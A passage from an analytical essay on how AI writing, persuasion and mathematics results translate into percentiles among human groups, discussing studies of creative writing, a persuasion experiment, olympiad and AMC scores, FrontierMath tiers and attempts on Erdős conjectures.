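Most studies stop before the ranking. They put all the human texts in one pool and report how often the AI's text wins. It is tempting to read a 60 percent win rate as the 60th percentile, but it is compatible with very different rankings. Here are three systems that each face ten writers equally often:

| System's chance of winning | Overall win rate | Writers it usually beats | Percentile |
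|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against all ten | 60% | 10 | 100th |
| 90% against six, 15% against four | 60% | 6 | 60th |
| 90% against four, 40% against six | 60% | 4 | 40th |

A win rate is a percentile among texts. A 60 percent win rate means that the system's text beats a randomly chosen human text 60 percent of the time. GDPval's result for Claude Opus 4.1 is also a percentile among texts. Ranking the system among writers would require knowing who wrote each text.

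Disagreement among readers also moves win rates towards 50 percent. If readers picked the better text half the time and chose at random otherwise, a system that wrote better than everyone would win only 75 percent of comparisons.

### AI against trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, such as Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Readers then saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 members of the public with college degrees.

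Some of the AI passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same instructions and sample excerpts as the people. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that had extra training ("fine-tuning") on one author's complete works. The AI passages won this often:

| | Trained writers judging | General readers judging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, quality of writing | about 27% | about 57% |
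| Ordinary models, closeness to the author's style | about 29% | about 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

So ordinary models lost badly on quality when trained writers judged and won when the public did.

The percentages for ordinary models are converted from odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.87 for the fine-tuned models' quality among trained readers. This corresponds to a win rate of about 58 percent, not the 65 percent that simple odds of 1.87 to one would imply, because the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With a 58 percent win rate, that is (0.58 / 0.42) ÷ (0.42 / 0.58), or about 1.9. By the same conversion, trained readers preferred people to ordinary models by between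 2.5 and 3 to one, which Chakrabarty and colleagues overstate as a six- to eightfold preference.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports another figure for what appears to be the same experiment, with experts preferring human writing in 82.7 percent of cases. This is 124 of the 150 pairs, so it probably counts the pairs in which at least two of the three experts chose the human passage. If each expert independently has a 73 percent chance of preferring the human passage, a majority will prefer it about 82 percent of the time, so counting majority votes makes the same preferences look stronger.

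Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers mostly mentioned clarity, organisation and flow, while experts paid more attention to narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. The experts also agreed with one another more. Their agreement on the quality of the ordinary models' passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

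None of this gives the AI a percentile among the 28 writers. The data might allow a rough estimate, because each human passage has a known author. But 150 passages is only about five per writer, and with three trained readers per pair, each writer's win rate would be based on about 16 judgements. The standard error would be around 12 percentage points, too large to rank similar writers.

The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors they imitated. They were compared with other people's imitations of those authors, and most of the votes came from general readers. The result could easily be mistaken for a percentile, but it doesn't mean that the models wrote better than 93 percent of famous authors.

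The 28 writers are also a demanding comparison group. Most were graduate students, but nearly all had published in literary magazines and some had book contracts, so beating half of them would be much harder than beating half of all fluent adults. But 450 words is far shorter than a novel, and the writers worked from 20 excerpts, while each fine-tuned model trained on everything its author had published. The models date from 2024, so the experiment is a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

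### The choice of judges

Other studies show a similar divide between experts and the public. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six comparisons of AI and human writing:

| Human writers | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| average writers | average readers | AI better |
| top writers | average readers | AI better |
| writing students | writing students | about equal |
| average writers | a language model | equal |
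| professional writers (two studies) | literary experts | people better |

Ordinary readers preferred AI writing to the work of excellent human writers, but experts preferred the human work. The studies used different models and kinds of writing, so the judges may not explain the whole difference. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed the same passages to both groups.

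A rating of "the 50th percentile of skilled adults" in writing is incomplete until the tester says who the judges are. Experts seem the better choice for claims about literary skill, because they agree with each other more and can explain what they noticed. For claims about what will sell, the public's opinion matters more. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54 percent preferred the AI's. With a sample that large, the preference is very unlikely to be chance, but the quiz sampled readers, not writers, so it can't show what share of writers the AI would beat.

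Even a small panel can include people with very different tastes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared stories by AI models that work through a problem before answering with stories by models that don't. They preferred the first group's stories 55 percent of the time overall, but individual readers' rates ranged from 37 to 80 percent.

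AI judges would be cheaper than human ones but seem to make the results worse. In the same experiment, AI judges preferred the reasoning models' stories in 89 percent of comparisons on separate qualities such as engagement, while people preferred them in 58 percent. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an AI judge favoured AI stories over human ones, which did not match people's ratings. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) used human ratings for its main results after finding the same bias. Different AI scorers also ranked the texts inconsistently. A percentile based on such a judge could place a system above most writers because the system writes like the judge.

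### Creativity over many texts

Comparing one text at a time also misses repetition across texts. A reader may find a single AI story original but notice, after reading 100, that they share the same few ideas.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study that compared 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people. The models could write correctly in many forms, but their poems were very similar. They favoured rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we", and used a narrow vocabulary. The paper also describes a study that found that plot elements recur across AI stories, whereas people rarely reinvent one another's plots.

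Thousands of poems are enough to reveal habits like these, but not to rank a model among poets. A fair ranking on variety would compare 100 poems by the model with 100 by each poet. Comparing the model with all the poets together would be too harsh, because each poet has habits too.

The same survey describes a 2024 study in which professional writers judged stories against a fixed list of creativity tests. AI stories passed three to ten times fewer tests than stories by successful professional authors. The verdicts still depended on human taste, even though the list looks criterion-referenced, and the models are now old.

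### Persuading people

Persuasive writing has a more measurable aim, which is to change the reader's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. Each persuader held a typed conversation with a stranger about a British policy question. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something neutral:

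| Persuaders | Number | Average effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These conditions address many of the usual complaints that participants in human baselines are unmotivated.

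Choosing people by occupation worked less well than choosing them by results. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, yet they did about as well as the members of the public who had qualified through the tournament. Presumably most of the canvassers' experience was in speaking to people, which is a different skill from typing to them.

The canvassers were a better match for a second experiment, in which 18 of them tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their firm had raised money for the charity for years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

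Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, which most writing studies don't do. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that a new person from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of beating the AI, which would put it above the 99.9th percentile. That figure assumes that persuaders' abilities follow a bell curve, and it depends on how much those abilities vary. The debaters' results were too noisy to show any variation, so the researchers used an estimate from the other groups. Without those assumptions, beating all 56 debaters shows only that the AI is likely above about the 95th percentile of similar debaters.

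The ranking also depends heavily on speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was only level with the average coached debater. The unrestricted result is the right one for predicting what political campaigns could do, since they would have no reason to slow the AI down. For judging whether the AI argues more skilfully than the debaters, the restricted result is better evidence.

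Persuading readers differs from writing well. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false. An editor who checked facts might rank the same persuaders very differently.

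## Rating AI on mathematics

Mathematical answers are easier to judge than essays or arguments, because most are right or wrong regardless of the reader's opinion. Deciding who has the skill is harder, because nearly everyone can do some mathematics but hardly anyone can do research in it.

### Layers of skill

| Layer | Typical task | Who has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday numeracy | checking a bill | most adults |
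| School mathematics | solving a quadratic equation | people who took the course and remember it |
| Contests | a short puzzle that needs a trick | students keen enough to practise such puzzles |
| Olympiads | writing a difficult proof in an hour or two | a small number of teenagers with years of training |
| Research | proving something new | specialists, each in a small part of the subject |

Everyday numeracy is like fluency in English in that most adults have it, including many who aren't very good at it. For school-level mathematics, the tester has to decide how to treat people who have forgotten what they learned, since someone who passed an exam at 18 may be unable to answer the same questions at 40. Even people still at school vary a lot. Only 19 percent of 15-year-olds could answer the question about footprints and walking speed that Romero and colleagues used as an example.

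Most people who are skilled at contest and olympiad mathematics trained for it as teenagers, and many of the best are too young to count as "skilled adults". In research, hardly anyone is skilled at mathematics in general. For example, a first-rate number theorist may know less topology than a graduate student who works on it.

Each layer is a much smaller group than the one before, so the choice of layer can decide an AI system's rating. Imagine 100,000 adults, of whom 90,000 can do everyday arithmetic, 10,000 can also do final-year school mathematics, and 100 of those can also solve contest problems. A system beats everyone except those 100, who all beat it:

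| Reference population | People beaten | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Can do everyday arithmetic | 89,900 of 90,000 | 99.9th |
| Can do final-year school mathematics | 9,900 of 10,000 | 99th |
| Can solve contest problems | 0 of 100 | 0 |

On the scale in *Levels of AGI*, this system is a Virtuoso compared with people who know school mathematics, but at best Emerging compared with people who can solve contest problems. Either group could be the reference population for a rating of "mathematical ability."

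### GPT-4 in two school contests

The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are American contests with 25 multiple-choice questions each. The AMC 10 is for students up to tenth grade, who are about 16. The AMC 12 is for students up to twelfth grade, who are about 18, and it covers more advanced topics. OpenAI reported these scores out of 150 in 2023, with percentile ranges:

| | AMC 10 | AMC 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 (6th to 12th) | 60 (45th to 66th) |
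| GPT-4 without image input | 36 (10th to 19th) | 48 (19th to 40th) |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 (10th to 19th) | 30 (4th to 8th) |

The ranges come from the previous year's contests, and OpenAI warned that they probably have wide uncertainty.

GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10, no better than guessing. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. Each of the 25 questions has five options, so guessing every answer gets about five right and scores 30. A blank paper scores 37.5. If GPT-4 answered every question, it got five right. A student with five right answers who left the other 20 blank would have scored 60, so GPT-4's percentile was low partly because it didn't leave questions blank when it couldn't answer them.

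GPT-4 ranked much higher on the AMC 12 than on the AMC 10 because it got about twice as many questions right. The AMC 12's older entrants probably lowered its percentile there, since they have had up to two more years of school mathematics. A score of 30 was at the 6th to 12th percentile on the AMC 10 and the 4th to 8th on the AMC 12, although the questions also differed.

Luck may explain some of that. With ten right answers out of 25, the standard error is about 2.4 questions, or 15 points. The version of GPT-4 without image input scored 12 points lower on the AMC 12, which put it in the 19th–40th percentile range instead of the 45th–66th.

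### Were the models of 2023 only "Emerging"?

Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging in mathematics, which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. GPT-4's percentiles on other exams make that look harsh:

| Exam | Who takes it | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | university applicants | about 89th |
| GRE Quantitative | mostly people applying to graduate school | about 80th |
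| AP Calculus BC | secondary school students | 43rd to 59th |

University applicants are probably better at school mathematics than most adults. If "skilled adults" means people who know some school mathematics, then beating 89 percent of applicants should be enough for GPT-4 to be rated Competent. GPT-4 would have ranked much lower among people who can solve contest problems.

Morris and colleagues rated a group of models that included weaker ones, such as Meta's Llama 2. They also wrote that a model that can do mathematics but isn't reliably correct doesn't perform well enough to count as general. A rank on a single exam doesn't show whether a model is reliable, because a student who makes careless mistakes can still outscore most of the others.

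The rating is now far out of date. By 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, and the best no longer had much trouble with school contests.

### A perfect score at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the most prestigious contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems over two days, and each problem is worth 7 points. According to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026), seven of the 666 contestants in 2026 had perfect scores.

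An AI system with a perfect score therefore beat 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9 percent, and tied with the other seven. That is just below the 99th percentile needed for Virtuoso (which the latest version of *Levels of AGI* calls "Exceptional"), even though nobody did better. If only six contestants had perfect scores, the system would have beaten 99.1 percent and qualified. It would also have qualified if half of the ties counted as wins, which gives 99.5 percent.

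A Superhuman rating requires outperforming everyone, and no system could have done that on this test because seven contestants had already earned the maximum score. Even a system that could solve far harder problems would only have tied with them.

Each country can send at most six contestants, so the 666 who compete aren't the 666 best young mathematicians in the world. The seventh-best student in China might beat most of them but can't compete, while a country with little tradition of such contests can send six beginners. Choosing the best 666 students regardless of country would probably produce more perfect scores and so lower the percentile of an AI system with a perfect score.

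"Gold-medal level", the usual description of AI results at the olympiad, is also a rank. About half of the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one in twelve gets gold. A system that just reaches gold is therefore at about the 92nd percentile of contestants. The score needed for gold varies from year to year with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the field.

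It also matters who marks the proofs, as it did for GPT-4's bar exam essays. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's. Any AI score that the organisers haven't confirmed, even a perfect one, is a company's claim. Losing a single point would put a system below all seven of the top contestants in 2026.

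### Problems from research mathematics

FrontierMath tests mathematics beyond olympiad level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, commissioned hundreds of unpublished problems for it from professional mathematicians. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark, the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems.

FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to research-level problems, and Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally hard ones. Epoch AI held a symposium for Tier 4 and asked each mathematician there to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research. A Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Models usually answer with a number or formula that a computer can check, so they don't have to write a proof.

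The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI kept 48 private. GPT-5 Pro set an early record by solving six of the private problems, or 13 percent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent for that model, which would mean it missed one private problem.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, which is a reason for some caution. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see, compared with 25 percent of the others. A system that misses only one problem must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI couldn't see.

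Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven other flawed ones, leaving 43. Scores from before and after the update therefore aren't strictly comparable, but 19 flawed problems out of 50 can't explain a rise from 13 to 98 percent.

These scores are shares of problems solved, not percentiles, and nobody has published a human baseline for Tier 4.

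### Forty mathematicians in eight teams

Some of the easier FrontierMath problems have a human baseline. It comes from a contest that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2025 for about 40 people with evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how the contest worked.

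The contestants formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. Seven were general questions that a clever undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were advanced questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI chose to suit the experts taking part. Everyone outside the top three teams got $150, and the winning team got $1,000.

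The average team solved 19 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium setting, solved 22 percent, or five questions. This is weak evidence that the model beat the typical team of mathematicians. Most teams solved between three and six questions, so one more correct answer could have tied the model with the best of them, and one fewer could have put it below average. If every team was within that range, the average implies that between three and six of the eight teams did worse than the model, which puts it anywhere from the 38th to the 75th percentile of teams.

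The time limit also held people back. Teams had four and a half hours for 23 questions, which is less than 12 minutes per question, or about 50 minutes of one person's time if the team split them up. The problems can take an expert hours or days. In a survey afterwards, contestants said they had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite question, whereas o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per question.

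Also, no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so some teams faced questions that none of their members had the background for. Epoch AI therefore also counted the questions that at least one team had solved, which came to 35 percent. But that count gives people up to eight attempts at a question, while the model gets only one. A second attempt can help a model too. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in one run, and eight when Epoch AI combined two runs.

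### Adjusting the human score

The contest used a larger share of Tier 3 questions than FrontierMath as a whole. To estimate how people would do on the full set, Epoch AI worked out the success rate in each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of FrontierMath:

adjusted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 + 0.4 × Tier 2 + 0.4 × Tier 3

| | Questions in the contest | Share of FrontierMath | Value of one question in the adjusted score |
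|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 points |
| Tier 2 | 3 | 40% | 13.3 points |
| Tier 3 | 16 | 40% | 2.5 points |

The adjustment raised the average team's score from 19 to about 30 percent, and the combined result from 35 to 52 percent. Epoch AI put the most informative human baseline somewhere between 30 and 50 percent.

Those figures depend heavily on the three Tier 2 questions. Each counts for more than five times as much as a Tier 3 question, so if they were easy for their tier, the adjusted scores are much too high. The results for o4-mini suggest that they were. The same adjustment gave it about 37 percent, but it got 19 percent when Epoch AI tested it on the full set.

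Epoch AI acknowledged this and doubted that the adjustment was sound. If the adjustment inflates people's scores in the same proportion as the model's, the corrected human range would be about 15 to 27 percent. This correction is crude, because people and models may find different questions easy, but it shows that the 30 to 50 percent range is unreliable.

Even an accurate figure would describe teams working quickly in one city, on easier problems than those in Tier 4. The figure also predates the 2026 corrections. It was useful in 2025 as a rough sign that models had reached the range of strong human teams working under time pressure, but it can't give Astra a percentile.

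### When few people can solve a problem

A better-funded contest wouldn't fix this for Tier 4. Testing 30 specialists on each of the 43 problems, with a week for each attempt, would take about 25 years of specialists' time. Percentiles near the median would still have a standard error of about 9 points. For many techniques, there may not be 30 specialists to recruit. The people best able to solve a problem are often its authors, who can't take part. In Epoch AI's contest, the organisers had to drop one of the original general questions because its author was among the contestants.

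Even with perfect data, a system's percentile would depend on the reference group. If there were 100,000 mathematicians in the world and only 50 could solve a certain problem in a month, a system that solved it would beat the other 99,950 and rank at the 99.95th percentile. Among specialists in the relevant technique, who might be those 50 and ten others who would fail, the same system would beat only ten people and rank at the 17th. A system that failed would be at the 0th percentile of both groups. A single problem only separates people who can solve it from those who can't, so the percentile of a system that solves it is the share of the chosen group who can't.

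Combining problems from many fields makes it too easy for an AI to beat every individual, as in the earlier example of a test on ten professions. Participants in the project told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all 50 of the original Tier 4 problems. If the most versatile mathematician alive could solve five in a reasonable time, GPT-5 Pro was already at the 100th percentile when it solved six. Its successors, which scored 38 and 98 percent, would then also be at the 100th percentile.

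The Virology Capabilities Test deals with narrow expertise by ranking the system against each expert on questions in that expert's own area. This works much less well for Tier 4, where a problem may be the only one that uses a particular technique. A virologist can answer many questions about influenza, but a specialist in that technique could be compared with the system on only one problem, and a single win, loss or tie can't distinguish skill from luck.

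It may also soon be hard to compare AI with mathematicians who work without it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 percent in April. Six percent credited it with a substantial research contribution. The same page gives Astra a record score of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. The index needs no human baseline because it compares AI systems with one another, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with a mathematician.

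In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have already solved but not published, so each problem has at least one human solver. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that four AI systems attempted ten such problems in the project's second round. Expert referees, who didn't know which system had written which proof, gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten. This shows that AI can do some of what individual specialists do, but with only one known human solver per problem, we can't tell what share of specialists would have succeeded.

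### Problems that nobody has solved

Adamczewski and Bloom built their test from 68 conjectures with no known solution, all posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

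A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, limited to 72 hours and $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Ranking these systems against people gives absurd results, because the percentile measures only whether a system solved at least one problem. When Bloom chose the conjectures, every mathematician had a score of zero, so Astra's two solutions put it at the 100th percentile, as would one solution or 68. The other four models also scored zero, which puts them at the 0th, 50th or 100th percentile depending on the rule for ties.

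Yet a fixed standard can measure large differences. In further attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution under the official rules costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts. A university could compare that figure with what it pays mathematicians.

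The oldest of the five problems shows how much a rank and a standard can differ. In 1931, Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 are an example, because they make every total from 0 to 15 in exactly one way. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Other sets have a smaller largest member, about 22 percent of 2ⁿ in the best set known before Astra. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

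Astra found a disproof in the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over the $300 budget. Astra therefore failed the test, even though it ranked above everyone who had tried the problem in 95 years. The budget is reasonable for comparing AI systems fairly, but few mathematicians would care about the extra $105.

### How many people tried?

A problem may be unsolved because thousands of people failed or because hardly anyone tried. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. If only five competent people had tried such a problem, their failure would be weak evidence that it was hard. Even if they were a random sample, as many as 45 percent of similar people might have been able to solve it. Bloom chose his 68 problems partly to avoid this, and most of them have had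 a lot of attention in recent decades.

A supposedly open problem may also turn out to have been solved already. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had instead found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The model had seemed to rank above all mathematicians, but it ranked below at least those who had written the papers. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different skill from solving open problems.

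Later claims have held up better. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. Bloom called them "big news", according to SiliconANGLE, though none had yet been peer reviewed. Checking a proof by computer rules out most errors, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Announcements also leave out failures. A company that announces ten solutions may have tried 20 problems or 2,000. Fixing the 68 conjectures in advance gives a proper success rate, which was 3 percent for Astra. That is low, but very few mathematicians could expect to solve even one of these problems in three days.

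The human score of zero doesn't last. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many by proofs in a large OpenAI release that month. Anyone can now read those proofs, and future models may train on them. Epoch AI therefore compares models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. A test of people would need the same precaution, since students who have read a solution can reproduce it even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

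### Grading the problem instead

Another collection of unsolved problems is not scored by percentage. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI removes a problem from the collection once AI solves it, because later solutions won't be new discoveries. Epoch AI also estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems have no solution that its software could accept. If the true figure is 20 percent, a perfect mathematician would score 80 percent.

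Epoch AI instead grades each problem by how much a solution would matter:

| Grade | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | answers a question at least ten years old that two or more teams have worked on |
| Solid Result | a strong researcher would be happy if half of their results were at least this good |
| Major Advance | the typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
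| Breakthrough | the typical mathematician in any field would want to know, and it could be one of the year's best results in mathematics |

These grades still refer to people, but mostly to those who would read the result, so they work even when nobody else can produce it. "Solid Result" and "Breakthrough" also compare the solution with what mathematicians achieve. In research, the percentile could be replaced by comparing how many results of a given grade a system and a strong mathematician each produce in a year.

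Even that would cover only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says discovering what to prove is often much harder for him than proving it. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. A system that solved all 68 conjectures would have outdone every mathematician at answering Erdős's questions, but it would not have shown that it could come up with good questions itself.
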